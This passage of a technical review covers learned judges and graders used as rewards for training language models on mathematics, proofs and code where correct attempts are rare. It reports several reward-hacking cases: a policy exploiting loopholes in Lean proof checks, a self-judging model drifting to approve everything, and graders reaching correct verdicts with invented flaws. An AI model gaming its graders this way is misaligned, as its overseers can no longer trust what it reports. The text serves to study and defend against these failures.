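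Weak solving ability doesn't fully explain the ceiling on judging accuracy. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. If they had judged only by comparing the solver's answers with their own, and had never made the same mistake as the solver, they would have scored 80% and 70%. Qwen3-32B fell about 10 points short of that, so something besides solving ability apparently limited it.

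The practical benefit was small too. Zhou and colleagues filtered attempts with GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, then measured how much higher the success rate was among the accepted attempts. On the hardest problems, each judge raised it by at most 10 percentage points. Filtering worked best on easier problems. Where models succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5.

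Whether a judge caught a wrong answer depended more on which model wrote it than on the problem. On problems that every model had failed at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its *J* on that model's attempts would have been 0.17.

Weak models often make errors that are easy to see in the written solution. One problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. Stronger models are more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution is wrong but reads well.

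A judge can catch the failures of a small, weak policy more easily than those of a strong policy working on problems that are hard for everyone. The judge may therefore become less accurate during training, as the policy stops making careless errors but still makes subtle ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length before giving a verdict. These judges still accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems and missed more errors by stronger solvers. Unlike the other judges, they caught errors more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped most on problems that were already the easiest to judge.

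The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can solve many of the problems they could not. Tests of graders have also moved to harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2026) tests graders on leading models' answers to recent, difficult, open-ended mathematics questions. People spent more than 500 hours marking the individual steps of these answers. Of the 29 systems tested, the open-source graders did worse than the closed ones, apart from a few standouts.

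### A judge's probability as the reward

Zhou and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results can't show how much these errors matter in practice. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO against a judge that never saw the right answers. Their company, FuturixAI, had built the judge from a language model with about 27 billion parameters.

This judge writes no explanation. It reads the problem and the attempt, followed by a question with fixed options, such as whether the final answer is correct or incorrect. An added output layer then turns its internal representation into a probability for each option. Language models tend to favour options in certain positions, so Agnihotri and Kapoor asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probability *p* of "correct" as follows:

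$$r = \sigma\!\left(1.036\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - 0.556\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The adjustment lowers a probability of 80% to 71%. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted its two constants on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed during training.

The first experiment used 5,584 problems from the MATH data set, most of which the policy could already solve at least half the time. After 100 training steps, accuracy on 500 test problems had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. An otherwise identical run with rewards from the answer key reached 76.9%, and one with random rewards reached 72.8%.

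When only one of eight attempts was correct, the judge gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### Training on the problems the policy mostly failed

For the harder test, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 training problems that the base policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The policy had failed all eight attempts on 823 of these, and only those can count as cases of near-zero success.

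Even for them, the evidence is weak. A policy that succeeds 8% of the time fails eight times in a row about half the time. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy against the judge on all 1,758 problems, 17% of its attempts were correct. If it had solved none of the 823, it would have had to solve the other problems about 32% of the time, which is close to the upper limit of three in eight.

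The judge was less accurate on this set. When asked which step contained the first error, or whether there was none, it separated correct from incorrect attempts with an AUC of 0.781. With that AUC, an average of 1.5 failures would outrank the success in a group of one success and seven failures. The underlying language model without the special output layer scored 0.698. Asking the simpler question about the final answer gave an AUC of 0.89 on the attempts made during training, compared with 0.956 on the full problem set.

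All of these figures pool attempts at different problems, which probably makes the judge look better than it is. It can raise a pooled AUC just by giving low scores to every attempt at a hard problem, but that doesn't help GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem.

The judge did find real errors, though. Agnihotri and Kapoor restarted the policy partway through 800 failed attempts. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when restarted just before the step the judge had flagged, but only 6.9% of the time when restarted just after it. With a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about the same (9.1% before and 9.7% after).

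They therefore used both questions in the reward. If *r* is the adjusted probability that the final answer is correct, and *g* is the expected share of steps before the first error, an attempt scores

$$r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)\,g.$$

An attempt with an *r* of 0.1, whose first error comes after 60% of its steps, would score 0.37. A second run used only the answer key. A third scored attempts 1 if they matched the answer key and *g*/2 otherwise. Each run lasted 50 steps.

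| Reward | All 500 test problems | Hardest level of the test | Training problems, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% | – |
| Judge only | 74.1% | 48.9% | 19.6% |
| Answer key only | 75.3% | 50.6% | 23.0% |
| Answer key, with the judge scoring failures | 75.7% | 52.1% | 21.6% |

On the full test, the judge produced a gain of 1.9 points over the base model (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8), about 60% of the gain from the answer key. The difference between the two could be chance, because there was only one run of each kind, but Agnihotri and Kapoor treat it as real because accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge. They didn't repeat the random-reward run on the hard problems, so it is less certain here that the judge caused the improvement.

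The policy doesn't seem to have learned to solve new kinds of problem. After training against the judge, it solved 85.0% of the test problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 85.2% before. It became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

The experiment also gave it little opportunity to do more than that. Each step used 32 problems, so 50 steps covered 1,600, less than one pass through the set. Each problem the policy had never solved came up about once, with eight attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report separate results for the 823 problems, so their experiment can't show whether a judge's scores can lead a policy to its first success.

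The third run comes closest to testing this. In 42% to 51% of its groups every attempt failed, so the answer key would have given no signal, but the judge did. The result was 0.4 points better than with the answer key alone, far too little to distinguish from chance.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. During the hard-problem run, the judge gave attempts an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

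Grading errors may explain a little of this. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH problems and accepted no incorrect ones. If the checker here made errors at the same rates, the real success rate would have been about 19%.

Most of the gap probably comes from the change in success rate. Of the answers used to fit the two constants, 36% were correct. Suppose attempts of each kind look the same as before, but only 17% are now correct. The odds that any given attempt is correct then fall by a factor of

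$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36,$$

so an attempt that the judge scores at 60% really has about a 35% chance of being correct. The same reasoning explains why the judge was slightly too cautious on the full problem set, where the policy succeeded much more often.

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose readjusting the judge on about a hundred labelled attempts at hard problems. That should correct the probabilities, but it is less clear that it would help the policy. The adjustment would lower the scores of correct and incorrect attempts together, without changing their order. With a 50% threshold, it would also make the judge miss more correct attempts. The judge already recognized only 65% of them, while accepting 9% to 10% of the incorrect ones.

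A hundred labels would also be of little use if success were very rare. At a success rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts include no successes. With the error rates that Agnihotri and Kapoor measured, precision at that success rate would be about 6%, compared with 58% in their experiment.

The run showed no sign of reward hacking. The judge accepted the same share of incorrect attempts throughout, and the policy's answers didn't get longer. But the run lasted only fifty steps, and other policies have taken hundreds of steps to learn to exploit a grader's weakness.

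### When no stronger judge exists

In this experiment, the policy failed most of the problems, but the judge had about 15 times as many parameters and could probably solve many of them itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from using a strong model to train a weaker one, which a team training the strongest available model can't do.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the difference in strength matters a lot. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a judge trained from Qwen3-32B on attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, the policy it would later grade. GPT-OSS-120B labelled those attempts as correct or incorrect, and the judge earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label. The researchers then used this judge to train the policy on 3,000 problems without an answer key.

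The judge trained on the policy's own attempts worked better than judges trained on another model's attempts, and better than GPT-OSS-120B used as the judge. The researchers concluded that a judge needs to be clearly stronger than the policy and to have trained on the policy's own attempts. However, they selected the 3,000 problems because a rule-based program couldn't check the answers, not because the policy rarely solved them.

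The second condition also makes positive examples scarce again. The judge's training set contained 18,774 attempts, half of them correct. At a success rate of 1%, collecting that many correct ones would take about 940,000 attempts.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without a stronger judge. The task was to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. For each prompt, a language model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions, and the reward was the share that the judge answered yes to. The policy, a version of Cohere's Command R7B, started at 73.9% on a test with exact rules.

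| Judge | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| The policy as it was before training | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |
| Exact rules | 87.2% |

The policy learned nothing from a judge equal to itself. When Dash and colleagues used the policy as its own judge and kept updating it in both roles, accuracy fell to 55.1% by step 400. The model could increase its reward either by writing better responses or by answering yes more often as the judge, and it drifted towards answering yes almost every time.

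This policy started out succeeding most of the time. The simplified judge from earlier suggests that self-judging would work less well if success were rare. If a policy checks its own attempts by solving the problem again, *s* equals its success rate. At a success rate of 1%, *J* is positive only if two of its wrong answers agree less than about 1% of the time. A policy that often repeats the same wrong answer would fail that condition, and training would make that answer more common.

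Dash and colleagues got self-judging to work to some extent. They trained the model on examples with known verdicts and on its own most consistent recent verdicts, and they penalized it for approving parts of a response when the whole response had failed. With eight votes on each question, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The known verdicts had to come from outside the model. A program can supply them for bullet points and banned words, but experts have mostly supplied them for mathematical proofs.

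## Proofs: keeping the grader ahead of the prover

Grading a proof means reading the whole argument, because many proof problems have no final answer to check and a faulty argument can still reach a correct one. This makes expert labels slow and expensive to collect, and they go out of date as the prover's mistakes become subtler.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by retraining the grader as the prover improved. By the end, they did this without new expert labels.

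### Expert scores and invented flaws

They began with 17,503 contest problems, mostly ones that ask for a proof. A general reasoning model with no special training in theorem proving wrote the first proofs. These tended to be short and error-prone, so the team had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. They gave 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or gap. (Shao and colleagues don't say what share scored 1, so it is unclear how rare success was at the start.)

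The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score *s*′. It has no reference solution. If the experts' score was *s*, and the grader's response follows the required format, its reward is

$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

The formula doesn't include the list of flaws. Suppose the fourth step of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score the proof 0. A grader that also gives a 0 earns full reward, even if it objects to the second step, which is correct. This is a particular risk when success is rare, because a grader can then earn nearly full reward by rejecting every proof with a made-up objection.

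Other models do reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 888 expert-annotated proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its rate fell to 55.1% when only rejections with sound reasons counted. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues asked experts to score the grader's criticisms and trained a second model to predict those scores. The second model checks whether the flaws the grader reports exist and whether they justify the grader's score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's quality score *q*, so a correct verdict with an invented flaw gets little or no reward.

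The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But both quality figures come from the second model, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from that model, so ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence.

### Rewarding the prover for admitting failure

Shao and colleagues then trained the prover with GRPO, using the grader's score as the main reward. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. So they made the assessment part of the task. If the grader scores the proof *s*, the prover's own assessment gives it *s*′, and the quality of that assessment is *q*, the reward is

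$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q.$$

The table shows the reward when *q* is 1, except in the last row, where it makes no difference.

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A group in which every proof fails can now provide a gradient. If the policy accurately assesses one of eight failed proofs and calls the other seven correct, GRPO gives the accurately assessed one an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone correct proof would get. This teaches the policy to recognize when a proof has failed, which is useful if it can then revise the proof, but it doesn't directly teach the policy how to prove the theorem.

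### Labelling proofs without experts

As the prover improves, a single check misses more of its errors, but many checks together can still catch them. If one check finds a certain flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent checks will find it 99.9% of the time. Shao and colleagues used repeated checks instead of experts to label new proofs. They then trained the grader on those labels to find more flaws in a single pass, so that it could stay ahead of the prover.

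Their labelling rule works as follows:

1. The grader checks a proof *n* times.
2. Whenever a check reports a flaw, the model reviews that criticism *m* times, and a majority vote decides whether it is valid.
3. If at least *k* of the checks that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no check turns up a valid flaw, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

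This rule replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give the rate of agreement or the values of *n*, *m* and *k*.

In each round, DeepSeekMath-V2 trained the grader first and then trained the prover from the grader's weights, so one network did both jobs. When Dash and colleagues used a policy as its own judge, it drifted towards approving everything, because approval raised its reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 has some protection against this because its grader is rewarded for matching a label, not for giving high scores, although in the last two rounds the model also produced the labels.

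### Flaws that no check can see

The rule can supply positive examples for hard problems that nobody has solved by hand, which is just what a team needs when success is rare. But it defines a correct proof as one in which repeated checks find no confirmed flaw. How safe that is depends on how visible the flaw is to a single check:

| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Flawed proof passes 8 checks | Flawed proof passes 64 checks |
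|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the model has learned a theorem without one of its conditions. More checks will repeat the mistake. If one check does find the problem, the reviews in step 2 may reject the criticism because they rely on the same wrong version of the theorem. The proof then gets a 1, the grader learns to accept this flaw, and the prover earns full reward for repeating it. Further rounds of automatic labelling can't be relied on to correct the error, because the labels come from the same model.

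As with lucky guesses, undetected flaws do the most damage when success is rare. Suppose 5% of proofs contain a flaw that no check can detect, and the rule labels all other proofs correctly. If 60% of proofs are correct, one in 13 positive labels is wrong. If only 1% are correct, five in six positive labels are wrong. The flawed proofs would then limit the prover as a convincing wrong style does, and its success rate could never rise above one in six.

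In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable agreement between models can be. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped these proofs by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote them, and people checked a sample from each group. For a group to pass, its verdicts had to match the human ones at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.

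Only 18 of the 30 groups passed. Those 18 agreed with people 94.3% of the time on average, partly because the team had discarded the groups that disagreed. Yang and colleagues didn't have a model review each criticism, so the labels for DeepSeekMath-V2 may well be better. Still, even unanimous verdicts were too unreliable to use in the other 12 groups, and the team needed human judgments to identify those groups.

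### Who marked the competition results

Shao and colleagues tested the final model on several competitions. For each of the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks.

They also used IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), published in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

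| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | Ahead of Google's IMO gold-medal model on the basic half, close behind on the advanced half | Experts |
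| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own grader |
| IMO 2024 shortlist (31 problems) | Scores rose with repeated revision | Its own grader |

The last two rows are weak evidence, because a prover trained against a grader should do well by that grader's standards. The expert marks are much more convincing. The search picked the proofs that the grader scored highest out of hundreds of candidates, which should have exposed any common blind spot, yet experts still gave those proofs high marks. When a proof fell short, the model usually identified the real problem itself.

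However, only four problems across the three contests lacked a complete solution, so there were few chances to see a flawed proof pass. Shao and colleagues didn't train a prover against a fixed grader for comparison, so it isn't clear how much retraining the grader contributed.

### Revising a proof until the grader accepts it

Repeated revision can also lead to what *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a Cognitive Well. The model keeps revising a proof until both it and the grader treat the proof as basically correct, even though it is deeply flawed. The effect is similar to reward hacking, though no training takes place. Each revision removes flaws that the grader has pointed out, so the remaining flaws are increasingly ones it can't detect.

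Their main example is a system that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built around Gemini 2.5 Pro. It revises a proof until the proof passes five checks in a row, and it can make up to 100 separate runs at a problem. It produced an accepted proof for 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench. Luong and colleagues report that experts gave it 24.8% of the marks, or 52 points out of 210. Each problem is worth 7 points, so at most seven of the 28 accepted proofs can have been fully correct.

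Dang and colleagues ran the system themselves, only once per problem, and it finished 15 proofs. An automatic grader with a reference solution gave full marks to 14 of these and zero to the other. That grader misses some errors that experts catch, but the number of runs may also explain much of the difference. Suppose each run at a problem the system can't solve has a 5% chance of ending in a false acceptance. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. If the system stops at the first accepted proof, extra runs at such a problem only make it more likely to accept a wrong proof.

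The one proof wrongly accepted in their run contained a statement that it was incomplete, followed by two claimed partial results. The system's grader accepted it in 6 of 20 fresh checks, but in none of 20 after they deleted that statement. The grader had apparently checked whether the partial results were right, not whether they solved the problem.

To address this, they extract the claims that a proof depends on and ask fresh copies of the model to prove or disprove each one without seeing the proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the advanced problems, while a version without this step scored 34.3%, even with ample compute.

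They argue that seeing the flawed proof distorts the model's judgement, but their direct test of this is less convincing. The model settled 30 of 73 extracted claims when it saw each claim alone, and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the whole problem. With those attempts, it failed on 20 of the 30 claims it had settled before, but the totals imply that it also settled 15 it had previously failed on, so much of the change was probably chance.

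Dang and colleagues also found that the stricter of two versions of their grader worked better in the full system, even though the other version agreed with experts' marks much more often. They compared the two on 1,000 proofs with expert marks, counting six or seven marks out of seven as acceptance. The stricter version accepted 73.9% of the good proofs and 17.2% of the bad ones. The other, which also saw three earlier attempts at the problem, accepted 91.2% of the good proofs and 26.9% of the bad ones. A false rejection only triggered another round of revision, while a false acceptance could end the search with a wrong proof.

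### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

Another way to make a grader stricter is to check each proof several times and reject it if any check finds a flaw. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) found that this worked much better than a majority vote, which barely helped. A majority vote misses any flaw that most checks miss. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of eight independent checks will find it only 6% of the time, but at least one will find it 94% of the time.

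Every extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a correct proof. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, 78% of correct proofs pass all eight checks when there are eight, and only 14% pass all 64 when there are 64.

Kong and colleagues used the rule with eight checks for a grader they trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. The table shows how the grader's performance on 94 proofs kept out of training changed as they added each part of their method.

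| Version of the grader | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as positives | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All 8 checks must pass | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The rule cut the false positive rate from 23% to 15% and lowered the acceptance of correct proofs by two points. If the eight checks were independent, almost no flawed proofs and only about 19% of correct proofs would pass all of them. The actual changes were far smaller because the checks mostly agree with one another, whether they are right or wrong.

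The percentages fit a test set of 34 correct and 60 flawed proofs, which would mean that nine flawed proofs passed every check. A flaw that one check finds half the time would pass eight checks only 0.4% of the time, so most of those nine proofs must have had flaws that the grader almost never detects. For a prover with a 1% success rate, the rule would raise precision only from about 3% to 5%.

The shortage of positive examples did more harm than the rule. Most of the hard-to-judge proofs that Kong and colleagues added were flawed, and the grader began rejecting too many proofs. To correct this, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. They kept about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as positive examples, though these were again labeled correct only because strong models found no flaw in them. The grader then accepted 81.4% of correct proofs, up from 56.8%.

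Experts sometimes mark flawed proofs as correct, so a strict grader that rejects a proof they accepted may be right. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had marked as correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained a serious error that the experts had missed, nine had a minor one, and GPT-5 was wrong about the other two. With Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 such rejections were wrong. How many correct proofs a strict grader rejects therefore depends on how good the grader is.

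### Partial marks for incomplete proofs

A team can give credit for partial progress as well as for complete proofs. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the schemes during training. One scheme gives one point for a certain inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps proofs with a certain gap at five points.

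Like partial credit from unit tests, these marks can separate attempts that would all fail under all-or-nothing grading. But GRPO magnifies small differences in score. If only one attempt in a group earns a point, and earns it for a standard opening that doesn't help complete the proof, GRPO reinforces that opening as strongly as it would a lone complete proof.

Before this training, the model learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows the average marks Gemini 3 Pro gave the model on two tests. The second, ProofBench, is a separate set of 145 competition problems.

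| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Reinforcement learning with the marking schemes helped considerably on ProofBench but hardly at all on IMO-ProofBench, where nearly all the improvement came from imitation. The results also provide little evidence about tasks with near-zero success rates, because Qu and colleagues removed the problems on which no attempt succeeded. Of the remaining problems, only 2% to 3% had no success in a group of 16 attempts.

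An experienced evaluator compared a sample of the final proofs with Gemini's marks and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Gemini's marks were occasionally a little too high, and one was far too high, for a long calculation with an algebraic error. Marking schemes may also undervalue unusual proofs, and a policy's first success on a hard problem could easily be unusual. Luong and colleagues found that their automatic grader, which had a reference solution and marking guidelines, sometimes gave correct proofs too low a mark when they took an unconventional route.

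### Proofs that a computer can check

If a team can state a theorem in a formal language, it doesn't need a learned grader, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check the proof. But the program around the proof assistant must also be sound. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of accepted proofs jumped around the 80th training step because the policy had found loopholes in the checks. The developers added stricter checks on the Lean code and resumed training from that step, which largely stopped the exploits.

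Translating an ordinary written proof into Lean is difficult, but a team can do it once, when building the grader's training data. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a set of 10,634 proofs whose steps were labeled using Lean, without human marking. Graders trained on this set read ordinary mathematical prose, and they did better than graders trained the same way on PRM800K's human labels. The set's positive examples are labeled correct because they passed a formal check, not because a model failed to find a flaw. Stronger formal provers could extend the method to harder proofs, but only to those the provers can produce.

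## Code: how many successes the grader needs to see

Programming tasks often come with tests, so a team can label thousands of attempts with little effort and then choose how many successes to show the grader. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWE-RM* for software engineering, where a policy must fix a reported fault in a large existing program. They wanted a grader that doesn't run the code, because tests for real projects are often incomplete or unrelated to the fault.

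The policy opens files, edits them and runs commands, for up to 100 rounds. The grader, which they built from the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the full record of this work and the final change to the code. It then answers YES or NO to whether the attempt resolved the request. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the log probabilities of the two answers, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}.$$

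A model that gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2 therefore produces a score of 0.75. The records are so long that a grader with room for about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could read only 12.5% of attempts in full, compared with 99.5% at 128,000.

The training labels came from tests that fail on the faulty program and should pass once the fault is fixed. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 100,000 of these were usable. They dropped every task on which no attempt succeeded, because they suspected unfair tests or vague descriptions. This probably made the labels more accurate, but it also removed the tasks where success was rarest.

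### Fewer successes in the same amount of data

Shum and colleagues measured the effect of scarce positives by varying the ratio of positive to negative training examples while keeping the total fixed. They tested each grader on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, with 32 attempts per task from each of two policies. The success rate for a single attempt was 51.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 67.0% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. "Best of 32" is the share of tasks solved when the grader chose one of the 32 attempts.

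| Positives to negatives | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

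The number of positives falls by a factor of six from the first row to the last. The grader ranked Flash's attempts almost as well, with AUC falling from 0.805 to 0.778, but its calibration error more than quadrupled. The grader trained at 1:8 still chose well among attempts, beating a single attempt by Flash by 8.6 points.

But neither AUC would be high enough to find a very rare success. If a policy produced one success and 999 failures, about 195 failures would outrank the success at an AUC of 0.805, and about 222 at 0.778.

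### Why the ranking survives

A grader's score combines how much an attempt looks like a success with how common successes were in training. For an ideal grader, Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{correct})}{P(x\mid \text{incorrect})} + \ln\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

Here *x* is the attempt, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the training data. Only the first term on the right depends on the attempt. Changing the ratio of positives to negatives from 2:1 to 1:8 divides every attempt's odds of success by 16, so a score of 80% becomes 20%, but the order of the attempts stays the same.

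This shift can account for nearly all of the calibration error at 1:8. If the log-odds of correct and incorrect attempts follow bell curves of equal width, an ideal grader with an AUC of 0.778, trained at 1:8, would give Flash's attempts an average score of about 16%, when 52% of them succeed. That gap of about 0.35 matches the measured error of 0.349. For Max, the same calculation gives 0.51, and the measured error was 0.541. The fit is looser at the middle ratios. The 1:4 grader was better calibrated than the 1:2 grader for both policies, which the class ratio can't explain.

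So the 1:8 grader was badly calibrated mainly because successes were much more common in the test than in its training data. A team with a weak policy has the opposite problem. If the team trained a grader at 2:1 and used it on a policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attempt that the grader scored at 90% would have less than a 0.5% chance of being correct.

### Whether rescaling can repair the scores

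If the training data differs from the policy's attempts only in its ratio of successes to failures, you can correct the grader without retraining it by subtracting the training data's log ratio from each attempt's log-odds and adding the policy's actual log ratio. This requires an estimate of the policy's success rate.

Such a correction can't change AUC. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that it is exact only if successes and failures each look the same in training as in use. Discarding failures at random meets this condition, but inventing new successes does not. In a test with SMOTE, which creates artificial successes by blending real ones, the correction did not reduce the calibration error, which was 0.090 before and 0.096 after. Planted solutions and repaired proofs could cause the same problem, since they may differ from the policy's own successes.

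Isotonic recalibration repaired the scores in that test. It fits a non-decreasing curve that converts each score into an observed frequency of success. But fitting the upper end of that curve requires labelled successes, which a team with a weak policy lacks.

A low overall calibration error can also hide errors on the rarer class. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that models underestimate probabilities for that class even when overall calibration looks good. They address this by measuring the error on positives and negatives separately.

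A repair is less certain to improve reinforcement learning. GRPO's normalization undoes any shift or positive rescaling of a group's rewards, as *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms. If a team used the log-odds as the reward, the constant from the class ratio would therefore cancel.

A constant-factor error in the grader's odds doesn't cancel when the reward is a probability. Suppose three attempts have 90%, 50% and 10% chances of success. With accurate scores, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the grader's odds are eight times too low, the scores become 53%, 11% and 1%, and the advantages become +1.39, −0.48 and −0.91. This kind of miscalibration distorts the update without reversing it, since the optimizer still favours the best attempt but now discourages the middle one instead of leaving it alone.

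### How much data, and whose attempts

Shum and colleagues also varied the total amount of training data:

| Training examples | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.481 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 |

Graders trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better when they had more attempts to choose from. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, extra attempts could make the choice worse, because each one was another chance for a failure to get an abnormally high score. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples barely improved the choice of the best attempt, but it helped the graders separate successes from failures more clearly.

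When success is rare, how much a grader can learn depends mainly on the number of successes, not the total number of examples. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proved that the error in a simple classifier's parameters shrinks as 1/√*n*₊, where *n*₊ is the number of positives. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extended this result to a wider class of models. With 500 successes and 500,000 failures, quadrupling the successes would halve the error, while quadrupling the failures would hardly change it. These theorems assume that the model has the right form and far fewer parameters than there are positives, so they are only a rough guide for large neural networks.

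They do suggest caution about the 2:1 ratio that Shum and colleagues recommend. A team with 500 successes could keep only 250 failures at that ratio, leaving a training set about as small as the worst one in the table. Keeping many more failures and correcting the log-odds afterwards seems better. The experiment on ratios doesn't test this, because it kept the total fixed, so each added failure replaced a success.

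Successes from another model could also fill the gap. Shum and colleagues compared graders trained on the tested policy's own attempts, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on both:

| Source of training attempts | Flash: AUC | Flash: calibration error | Max: AUC | Max: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.785 | 0.148 | 0.727 | 0.067 |
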